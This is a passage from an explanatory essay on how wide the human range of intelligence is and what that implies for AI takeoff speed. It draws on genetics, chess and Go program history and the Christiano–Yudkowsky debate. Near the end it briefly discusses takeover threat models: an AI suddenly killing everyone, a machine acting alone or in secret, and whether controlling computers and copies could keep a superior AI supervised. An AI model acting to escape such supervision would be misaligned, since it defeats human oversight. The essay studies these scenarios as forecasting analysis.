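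Differences are larger in ordinary jobs. Jørgensen cites a study of nearly 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, ten times as many per person as the rest, and the top programmer alone completed 8.3%, roughly 17 times the average. But not all the programmers worked on that software full time. Steve McConnell, a software author whose case appears in Communications of the ACM, cites a series of studies of professionals to support a tenfold difference. The dispute is partly about whom to compare. If a good developer is four times as productive as a weak one, the best could still be ten times as productive as the worst.

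### How much of this is ability

None of these ratios measures ability alone. A young scientist who has an early success gets grants, assistants and a better laboratory, which lead to more papers. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have are given more. If one of two equally able researchers has a lucky start, and their output then grows 10% a year relative to the other's, they will be publishing nearly seven times as much after 20 years. Readers of the blog post on Shockley suggested this as an alternative to the eight hurdles explanation. They also pointed out that the heads of large groups get credit for work that many others did.

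Jørgensen looked for such an effect among programmers by comparing those with more and less experience. The gap between good and weak programmers did not grow with experience, which is evidence against the effect. But the developers worked alone on set tasks, where a grant or a famous supervisor would not have helped, so the result is better evidence about skill than about careers.

The best evidence that ability matters even at the top comes from testing children and following their careers. The physicist Stephen Hsu discusses one such study in Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. Researchers gave the SAT, a college entrance exam, to children under 13 and followed those in the top 1%. By middle age, the top fifth of this group were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to hold a patent, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in science or engineering at a leading university.

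Their later success can't have caused their scores, though schooling and encouragement at home may have contributed to both. But the ratios exaggerate the differences in ability. Men who average 182 centimeters are only 4% taller than men who average 175, but they are nearly 30 times as likely to be over two meters tall, if heights in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimeters. Getting a patent or tenure also requires passing a high threshold, so a sixfold difference in the odds could come from a modest difference in ability.

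Grace's evidence therefore supports a wide human range in achievement, especially on difficult tasks with many steps, but gives much less support for a wide range in the underlying abilities.

### Broken rocket cars

In her other argument, Grace accepts that human brains are nearly identical in design. She asks us to picture a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is slightly slower than the slowest of them. Since the other cars are so similar, you might expect yours to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

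The slow cars are slow because something in them is broken. A mechanic could fix a leaking fuel tank in an afternoon, because almost all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. Inventing a rocket engine, by contrast, might take two centuries. AI Impacts argues that, in the same way, the smartest people may have the same brain design as everyone else, but with fewer faults.

The faults come from mutations. Suppose every child is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces the number of children a person has by 1%. If people carry 50 of these mutations on average, natural selection removes about half a mutation per person in each generation while one new mutation is added, so the average rises. At 100, selection removes one per person in each generation, and the average stays the same. By chance, some people carry 80 and others 120,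 so they differ in intelligence.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation would give the same spread whether the brain was easy or almost impossible to improve. We therefore can't use the spread to work out how hard it is to design a better brain. Although breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, we can't make it better by adding a random part.

Grace put this conditionally, since in 2015 nobody knew how much of the variation in intelligence came from harmful mutations. New mutations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, estimates that standard genetic markers, most of them common, can account for about a third of the variance in test scores, and common variants are usually old. But her conclusion would still hold if the variation came from old variants with tiny effects, because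 it requires only some source of variation that is unrelated to how hard brains are to design.

A reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of the design they already had. Grace thought this would be strange, because the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has made, and if so many people are working on it, they should not have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. This is probably right for a machine that engineers build part by part. It is less convincing for one that learns, because a program with a serious bug or too little training can have a good design and still perform badly. Its builders could then improve it very quickly by fixing the bug or training it more.

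### Combinations of genes that nobody has been born with

In the invented example, a person with none of the harmful mutations would be ten standard deviations from the average, so far that no such person would ever be born by chance. Even Einstein would have dozens of the mutations, and a brain of the same design could be much more intelligent than his. So the reasoning that makes human variation useless for predicting the speed of AI also suggests that the most intelligent people are nowhere near the limit for a human brain.

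Other writers had already tried to estimate how far genetics could raise intelligence above the human range. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered what would happen if parents using in vitro fertilization implanted whichever of several embryos had the highest genetically predicted intelligence. They assumed the predictions for embryos from the same parents would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred would add only about 19, because each extra embryo is less likely than the last to be the best.

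Shulman and Bostrom thought that this by itself would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years. They expected much more from combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to a 2009 proposal by Shulman. Several generations could take a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. If every round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to 215, higher than we should expect to find in anyone now alive. Later rounds would add less, since selection uses up genetic variation. The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm.

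Hsu's estimate goes much further. He begins with a scale that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau used to rank theorists. Each one-point step is a tenfold difference in impact, and lower scores are better. Landau put Einstein at 0.5 and eventually put himself at 2, which made Einstein's impact about 30 times his own. Hsu thinks the scale could continue well past Einstein.

He estimates that roughly 10,000 genetic variants are involved, each with a very small effect. If everyone had an even chance of getting the helpful version of each, the average person would have 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu gets the same total by a slightly different calculation and converts it to an IQ of more than 1,000, though he admits that such a score may not mean anything. The more variants there are, and the less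 each one matters, the further the best possible combination is from anyone who has ever lived. With only 100 variants, it would be ten standard deviations above average.

The estimate assumes that the effects simply add up, even in combinations far outside any that geneticists have observed. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), by a biologist, ridicules the idea of turning every gene up to its maximum as if each had its own knob. Hsu does have precedents from farming, where breeders have changed some plants and animals by as much as 30 standard deviations, and broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. But if Hsu's arithmetic is applied to height, which has a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, it gives a man almost nine meters tall. His skeleton would fail long before he reached that height, and brains may have limits too.

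Hsu also expected progress in prediction that did not come. In 2014 he thought that within about ten years, geneticists might be able to predict a person's IQ to within 10 points from DNA. That would mean accounting for more than half of the variance. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, genetic scores published in 2022 accounted for 4.9% of the variance in IQ when researchers compared siblings, and even a perfected score of this kind would reach only 14%. Comparing siblings matters because families differ in upbringing as well as in genes, and an embryo's rivals are all from the same family. Using the method behind Shulman and Bostrom's figure, we can see roughly what this does to the gains:

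| Share of IQ variance that the genes predict | Average gain from choosing the best of ten |
|---|---|
| 50%, as Shulman and Bostrom in effect assumed | 11.5 points |
| 33%, the estimate for common variants | 9 points |
| 14%, the ceiling from comparing siblings | 6 points |
| 4.9%, the scores of 2022 | 3.6 points |

Real IVF patients usually have fewer than ten embryos to choose from, which brings the last figure down to around 2.5 points. Hsu had expected 15 or more.

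Weak prediction is a serious problem for parents who want to select embryos today, but it matters less for Hsu's claim about what is possible. The spread that genes produce is proportional to the square root of their share of the variance, so if common variants caused only 14% of the variance, Hsu's hundred standard deviations would shrink to about 37, which is still far outside the human range. The claim is weakest in assuming that thousands of small effects keep adding up, which nobody can test on people who are all within a few standard deviations of average.

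A mind 100 standard deviations above average need not be incomparably greater than an average one. A man that far above average in height would be about nine meters tall, which is only five times the average. If intelligence varied like height, Hsu's superhuman would be only a few times as intelligent as the average person, measured on a scale with a true zero. Under Shockley's model, such a person might still achieve far more than five times the average, because advantages at each step multiply.

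The genetic estimates are evidence that intelligence above Einstein's is possible, but they don't indicate how long AI researchers will take to reach it. A breeder can combine thousands of genetic variants that have already been tried out naturally in living people, without understanding what any of them does, but AI researchers have no comparable stock of variants to combine.

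## How long game programs took to pass from beginner to champion

Brains and genes are only indirect evidence about machines, but people have tracked how well machines play games since the 1950s. If going from ordinary to brilliant takes little extra work, a program should reach champion strength soon after it can beat a beginner. AI Impacts found in 2015 that chess programs had taken about 40 years to cover most of the human range, and Go programs about 25. It later studied these games more carefully and added some other tasks.

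### What a rating gap means

Chess players, and many Go players, measure strength with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings gives the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If the gap is D points, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.24. At 1,500 points below, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^3.75), or about 0.0002, which is one win in roughly 5,600 games. The computer science blog post *truth from zero* (2017) rates the Go program AlphaGo Zero over 1,500 points above the best human players.

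Like IQ, Elo has no true zero, but a 200-point gap predicts the same score anywhere on the scale, so we can compare gaps by the results they predict. Some games allow larger gaps than others. A careful player can always draw at tic-tac-toe, so no machine will ever be 1,500 points better than one.

### Forty-nine years of chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range between a beginner's rating of 800 and Magnus Carlsen's 2014 record of 2882. Programs took 49 years to cross it, from a 1957 program that Moravec rated at about 800 to Rybka, which reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in 2006. Counting Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as the end would shorten this to 40 years, but winning one six-game match by a single point doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

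The starting date is uncertain because Moravec gave no source for his figure. The 1957 program also seems to have been the first that could play a complete game, so machines may never have played below beginner level.

A stronger "beginner" makes the crossing shorter. Programs gained an average of 43 points a year over the 49 years, and at that steady rate the times would be:

| Starting level | Rating | Years to reach 2902 |
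|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 49 |
| Average player | 1500 | 33 |
| Professional | 2200 | 16 |
| Kasparov in 2006 | 2851 | 1 |

Programs covered the upper part faster than this. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, a little better than the average player, and a program had passed the best humans by 2005. That is still a long time, at 21 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no sudden jump between 1984 and 2018 worth ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came partly from a switch to faster test computers.

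Progress was probably this steady because computers were improving steadily. Grace's 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites estimates that a program needs about six times the computing speed to look one move further ahead, and that each extra move added about 200 points in the middle of the range. If computer speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes about five years, so faster hardware would add 40 points a year. One estimate of programs' actual improvement since 1960 is also 40 points a year. Grace doubts that hardware explains the whole trend, since that would leave no room for gains from better software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of recent gains to computing and the rest to better algorithms.

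The 49 years are therefore partly a measure of how quickly computers got cheaper. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which studies chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, finds that designers increased their computing power even faster than hardware improved, by spending more. On the 200-point estimate, a builder who suddenly bought a thousand times as much computing power would have gained nearly 800 points at once, enough to take an average player's level to a professional's. (The gains shrink at higher ratings, so the same purchase would have done less near the top.)

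### Other games, and two kinds of picture

The other cases rest on weaker evidence than chess:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the champion | 38, or at least 33 |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | About 21 |
| Jeopardy | Lower champion level | 2011, best players | 2 to 3 |
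| Naming objects in photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below expert | 2016, expert | 20 |

For checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia and calls the data somewhat unreliable. Its evidence that Arthur Samuel's program could beat a beginner in 1956 includes a report that IBM's share price rose after the company showed the program to shareholders. The end date is also unclear, because the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew due to illness. Tinsley was far better than any other player, so Chinook would have reached champion level earlier if "champion" had meant the second-best player in the world.

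Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, starts from programmers' informed guesses, because early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The Jeopardy figure covers only the top of the human range. AI Impacts suggested at least a decade for the whole range by assuming that Jeopardy resembles the other games, so we can't count that estimate as separate evidence that crossings are slow.

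The StarCraft figure combines two games. Korzekwa (2020), a researcher at AI Impacts, bases the starting date on private conversations about programs for the original StarCraft, but the end date on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional but not the best. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that in 2019 it placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, so up to 135 people may have played at its level or above. It may also have won more through speed and accuracy with the controls than through strategy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers this problem hard to resolve.

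Recognizing photographs is the clearest case of programs crossing the human range quickly. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), five people took the test without training, and their median error rate was 19%. The better of two trained annotators got 5.1% wrong. Programs passed the untrained median in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and the better annotator in 2015, with 4.5%.

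The human range used for ImageNet is probably too narrow. No one classifies ImageNet pictures professionally, and the "expert" had practiced on a few hundred images, whereas a chess champion has practiced since childhood. If we defined the top of the chess range as someone who had played a few hundred games, chess programs would have crossed the range much sooner. The test may also overstate the programs' ability, since AIhub reports that people still recognized objects better than such programs did in real-world use.

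Programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, took longer to make the last small step to expert level than programs took to cross the whole human range on ImageNet. Ophthalmologists caught 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% and cleared 84%. In 2016, a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives the gap between these programs as about ten years, but the dates are 20 years apart.

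### AlphaGo and the last few hundred points

In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. By 2011 the program Zen was a strong amateur. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that people had thought this was at least a decade away. Five months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

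*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the two versions of AlphaGo ratings of 3,144 and 3,739. That 595-point gap means the later version should score 97% against the earlier one. Chess programs gained 43 points a year, so they needed about 14 years to improve as much.

But those five months covered only the climb from a professional of the second rank (out of nine) to the top, and they followed decades of work by other people. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.

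Computing power also helped. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match with Lee, Brundage notes that extra hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional. He took this as a hint that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. He added that a team with the same methods and the computers of 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

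In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as a human beginner does. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Over three days it played 4.9 million games, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten a day.

Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion if we count the time researchers needed to find a good method, and about 33 hours if we count only the time that method took to run. AlphaGo Zero shows that a researcher can start training a program that plays at random and come back two days later to one that beats everybody, without the program spending a noticeable time at the level of an ordinary player. It doesn't show that going from beginner to champion was easy, because development effort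 also includes the time spent finding the method.

### Alexander's attempts to explain the record

Alexander had used Go in his *Superintelligence FAQ* as an example of AI crossing the human range quickly. Grace's charts changed his mind. In his 2017 essay for Slate Star Codex, he asks how programs can take decades to get from mediocre to brilliant if mediocre and brilliant people have nearly the same brain. He considers four explanations and finds none of them satisfying.

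He starts with Grace's own explanation, that harmful mutations can leave people with similar brains far apart in ability. He objects that a mouse should still be much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. This objection is fair for intelligence in general but weak for chess, because mice can't play at all, so there is no mouse-to-human distance to compare with the distance between people.

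He also suggests that brains are not built for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations per second. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while masters have learned to use more of their brains' computing power. If so, human players would range from barely functional to very good, and a program would take a long time to pass them all.

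If this is right, machines should cross the human range faster at tasks our brains evolved for. The case studies fit this prediction. At recognizing objects, which our brains evolved to do, programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to pass a trained one. Chess programs matched a beginner almost immediately, then took another 49 years to reach champion level. However, this compares only one task of each kind, and the ImageNet "expert" had hardly trained.

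Alexander gave up on the idea because of self-driving cars, which in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, even though driving uses evolved vision and coordination. This isn't a strong counterexample, because the worst drivers are often drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The range of human driving is therefore wide partly for reasons unrelated to how well brains can see and steer.

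The third explanation is that machines have uneven abilities, exceeding the best people at some parts of a task and falling below ordinary people at others. Suppose strength at chess is the average of calculation and judgment, and a champion scores 100 on both. A program that scores 150 on calculation and 0 on judgment averages 75, which puts it among good human players. It matches the champion once its judgment reaches 50, though it still judges positions only half as well. This describes the old chess programs fairly well. Alexander accepts the explanation but finds it incomplete, because he is still puzzled that the average lands inside the human range so often.

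Several of his readers answered that we only notice the tasks where machines take a long time to cross the human range. Kaj Sotala pointed out that "computer" was once a job title. Machines overtook those workers so quickly that nobody charted it. Another reader objected that this explains why machines are near our level on the tasks we compare, but not why they then take decades to pass us.

The selection of tasks can also explain some of the slow crossings. Suppose half of all tasks take machines one year to cross the human range and the other half take 40, and machines enter the range on new tasks at a steady rate. At any given moment, the tasks on which machines are within the human range will include 40 slow ones for every fast one. AI Impacts didn't sample in exactly this way, but board games attracted researchers and historians because the contest stayed interesting for so long. The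 project said in 2015 that it had not looked into arithmetic or poker. The record therefore shows that slow crossings happen, but is much weaker evidence of how common they are.

Alexander's last explanation is that Hofstadter was right about Einstein and the human range really is enormous. As rough support, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters. Chimp brains range from 275 to 500, so the largest and smallest human brains differ by nearly as much as the smallest human brain and the largest chimp brain. He compares humans to whales, which are so big that even proportionally small differences among them are huge in absolute terms. Two subspecies of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

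Like his encephalization figures, the result depends on subtracting instead of dividing, since one blue whale subspecies is less than twice as heavy as the other. The explanation also suggests that machines should spend most of their development within the human range, which was true of chess and Go but not of ImageNet.

Alexander saw that a wide range would not be entirely reassuring. Like Yudkowsky, he thought humans' quick evolution suggested that intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

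Some readers suggested a simpler explanation, that programmers taught the machines to play like people. They wrote human rules of thumb into chess programs, and the first AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves. A program that imitates people may well stay near their level for a while. DeepMind tested something like this by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves. The second network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within a day.

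### Programs that people improved

In every case in the record, people improved the programs. Deep Blue could not work on its own design, so its progress depended on how fast engineers had ideas and chipmakers delivered faster chips. AI Impacts acknowledges that the past pace would be a poor guide if machines took over that work. AlphaGo Zero did improve through its own play, but only at playing Go. Good's loop would require it to get better at designing Go programs.

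The programs were also narrow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that the champion chess programs could not be applied to other problems without significant human effort. AlphaZero used a single learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Researchers with such a method don't have to start again for each game, so the decades spent on each game separately may not imply a long wait for a more general machine.

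Games are also unusually easy to practice. A program can play millions of them and find out immediately who won, whereas a machine trying to become a better scientist would often have to wait for experiments, as Max More pointed out in 1998.

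## 2017 to 2023: the human range in the debate over takeoff speed

A few weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, François Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". As part of his case, he wrote that if the brain determined how much a mind could achieve, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that had seemed unsolvable and "take over the world". They do neither, so he concluded that something other than their brains limited what they could achieve.

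### Geniuses who have not taken over the world

Chollet thought that smart people are limited by their environment. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He argued that the same brain could do much more today, because most human problem-solving ability is in our books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He expected a machine with a superhuman brain to face the same limits as a smart person. He also thought it couldn't design a better AI alone, just as no single person could, because AI is the work of a whole civilization.

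Yudkowsky replied to Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. His main objection was that the smartest people are not different enough from everyone else to test Chollet's claim. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Similarly, the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon.

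This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could be far more capable than a person. But it works by treating the differences between people as very small, so it gives us no reason to expect much from a machine only slightly better than Einstein.

Chollet's premise is also doubtful. He wrote that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional" power, but the IQ scale has no true zero, so we can't say how much power would be proportional to an IQ of 170. Researchers who followed very able children into adulthood found that the ablest got noticeably more patents and university posts than the rest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Chollet by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

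The two men also disagreed about how much faster thinking would help. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold and giving them computers to work with, but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI would progress about 50 times as fast. In the simplest model of a bottleneck, this means that thinking takes up about 98% of research time. If it took up only half, even infinitely fast brains would at most double the pace. So even if Chollet is right that the environment is a bottleneck, he could be wrong about an explosion if thinking makes up enough of the work.

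Yudkowsky cited Kasparov's win in a game against thousands of people as evidence that one mind can outdo a large group. The thousands coordinated online, led by four strong young players. Adding people evidently didn't add much playing strength, probably because speech and writing are slow ways to combine thoughts. But chess is unusually hard to divide among people, and nobody could have built a Boeing 747 alone. AI research is probably easier to divide than chess but harder to divide than building a 747.

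### Experts who can't learn from experience

Chollet's argument raises the question of how much greater intelligence could help in a world as unpredictable as ours. In the 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala looks for an answer in research on human experts. According to this research, experts do well mainly because they have learned to recognize patterns. For example, a firefighter who has seen hundreds of kitchen fires notices at once when one is too hot and too quiet, and gets the crew out before the floor collapses.

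People learn such patterns only if they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges repeatedly get clear feedback on similar tasks, and they become very good. Clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts get much less feedback, and in some fields like theirs, experienced people do little better than novices.

The width of the human range therefore depends partly on the task. If all stockbrokers perform about equally badly, it may be because nobody can learn to predict share prices rather than because stockbrokers have similar brains, and a machine might do no better. But if the feedback exists and is too slow or scattered for one person to use, a machine that remembers every case might do much better than any stockbroker.

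Political forecasting shows that there can be room above the ordinary expert even in a difficult field. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the EU. The best of them, the "superforecasters", mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects. Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who always gives the true outcome a probability of p scores 2(1 − p)², so we can convert the scores into something easier to picture:

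| Forecasters | Brier score | Same score as always giving the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other volunteers, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away. Some spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. People seem to manage about three causes and six steps when they imagine how something will unfold, and he infers that a machine able to keep somewhat more in mind might predict much better.

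But the same research suggests a limit, because people's accuracy falls toward chance when they forecast political events three to five years ahead. Tripling the superforecasters' 300 days would give about two and a half years, which is close to that range. A mind a few times better than theirs might therefore have a real advantage in predicting the next year or two but very little in predicting the next decade. Sotala concludes only that we can't rule out AI gaining powerful abilities in a fairly short time.

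### A doubling in four years before a doubling in one

Most of these arguments compare a superhuman machine with people as they are now. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison, because less capable machines would already have changed the world by the time a superhuman one arrived. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on economic output rather than intelligence. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

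"Slow" is relative here. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which is much faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A machine slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still be enormously useful, so he expected growth to spend some time at 30% a year between 3% and 3,000%. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the two sides disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

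On this view, the top of the human range has no special importance. A mind a few times more capable than an unaided person would arrive in an economy that already had millions of machines almost as good, so it might be only slightly more capable than its competitors.

The best-known counterexample is the rise of humans, since chimps are only a slightly worse version of us and have almost no effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to build things was a side effect. A quality tends to improve steadily when a process works steadily on it, but side effects can change suddenly. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expected it to improve steadily too.

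### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage, and then he and Christiano discussed it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He rejected the test itself. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought weaker AI would not speed up growth much because regulators and institutions would hold it back. As an example, he said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

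He accepted that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but denied that it is almost as useful. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a reaction, it was very nearly able to, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built earlier aircraft, but these weren't just slightly slower versions of the one that succeeded. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may not have 95% of the ability, and even 95% of the ability may not have 95% of the effect.

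Yudkowsky also answered the argument about chimps by pointing out that evolution hadn't selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected our ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting each other, and their brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He took this as strong evidence that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once. In his view, AI developers might come across such a change before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

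This shows that sudden gains are possible, and Christiano's reply doesn't remove that possibility. But evolution had no way to make money from a half-finished human, whereas companies can sell a half-finished AI and put the money into the next one. Yudkowsky conceded that the usual method of training AI, which adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors, gives systems that are useful in many areas without being deeply intelligent. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), another conversation from the same series, he counts the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. (He and Christiano also made a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

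Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can do the parts that a machine can't. Suppose an AI does 95% of the work of AI research almost instantly, and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. Research then goes 20 times as fast, so this AI has already changed the field before a slightly better one arrives, as Christiano expected. When an AI can do the last 5% too, people no longer limit the speed of research, and progress may jump again, as Yudkowsky expected. If people can't do the missing part, because the machine has to act alone or in secret, there is no 20-fold stage and Yudkowsky's view is closer to the truth.

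Even a takeoff that passes through every stage could be quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

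### Geniuses but not gods

Christiano and Yudkowsky both assumed that humans are much more intelligent than chimps. The 2023 post *How Smart Are Humans?* questions this, with an argument similar to Hanson's about accumulated knowledge. It suggests that we may be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and that language accounts for the rest of our advantage. If language was a step that can't happen twice, we might get what the post calls "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", machines that are more intelligent than we are but not incomprehensibly so.

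Evidence from people without language can't settle this. A girl called Genie spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a language. Some researchers estimated that at 14 she had the mental age of a five- to eight-year-old, but the severe abuse she suffered could also explain that. A better reason to take the idea seriously is that no human could get to space without language, and we don't know what orangutans would eventually do if they had it.

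A reader replied that if sharing knowledge is what put humans ahead, machines should get much further ahead, because they can share it far better. A machine can copy itself, while a great physicist can spend years teaching a student and still not produce another great physicist. The post's author agreed that AI would probably end up with most of the power, but thought the source of its advantage mattered. If the advantage came from copying and computing power, people could limit it by controlling the computers and preventing the copies from talking to each other. The reader doubted this, since a group of AIs smarter than any group of people may be as hard to supervise as one brilliant AI.

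Another reader thought it was better to compare people's skill at AI research than their general intelligence, because that skill is what matters for an intelligence explosion. The reader added that even the best people are not very good at it. In 2000, for example, a paper in *Nature* described the benefits of the ReLU, a very simple component for neural networks. AI researchers ignored it for about a decade, rediscovered it, and had made it standard by 2015. The reader argued that a machine that had read every old paper could try all such ideas. The author answered that finding the useful ideas in so much material may take more computing than any machine can do, so even an excellent machine would overlook ideas that seem obvious later.

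This example is more relevant than most to a mind a few times as capable as a human one. A machine with no deeper insight than a good researcher could make use of forgotten papers if it had patience and a very good memory, so it might speed up AI research while still well inside the human range.

### How far a monkey is from a child

Also in 2023, users of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, debated how wide the human range is. The person who began the discussion thought the answer would determine how much time would pass between AI that is economically useful and AI that is dangerous. On this view, the range is wide because a typical chess player is much closer to a beginner than to Magnus Carlsen, and most people could not have invented general relativity any more than a chimp could.

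One reply was that the relativity example is circular, because however narrow the human range is, there will always be some task that only the people at the very top can do. Yudkowsky had similarly called the example circular when people used it to put Einstein far to the right on the scale of intelligence.

Another reply argued that most of the gap is a matter of training. A thousand years ago the typical person couldn't write, and now most people can, with the same brains. It would be fairer to compare how quickly different minds learn something new. A psychology paper from the 1960s did this with the task of picking the odd one out from a set of objects:

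| Learners | Attempts needed to learn the task |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 |
| Best human group | 138 |

The children needed 710 fewer attempts than the monkeys, and the best group needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps are about equal in absolute terms. In relative terms, the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, and the best group learned five and a half times as fast as the children. As with brain sizes, which gap looks larger depends on how we compare them. The children were also very young, so some of the human gap is due to age.

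Even a perfect measurement of the human range would not have given the LessWrong users the forecast they wanted, because the width of the range does not determine how long AI will take to cross it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes this objection to Bostrom's claim that the human range is narrow, and it applies equally to people who think the range is wide and expect a slow crossing.

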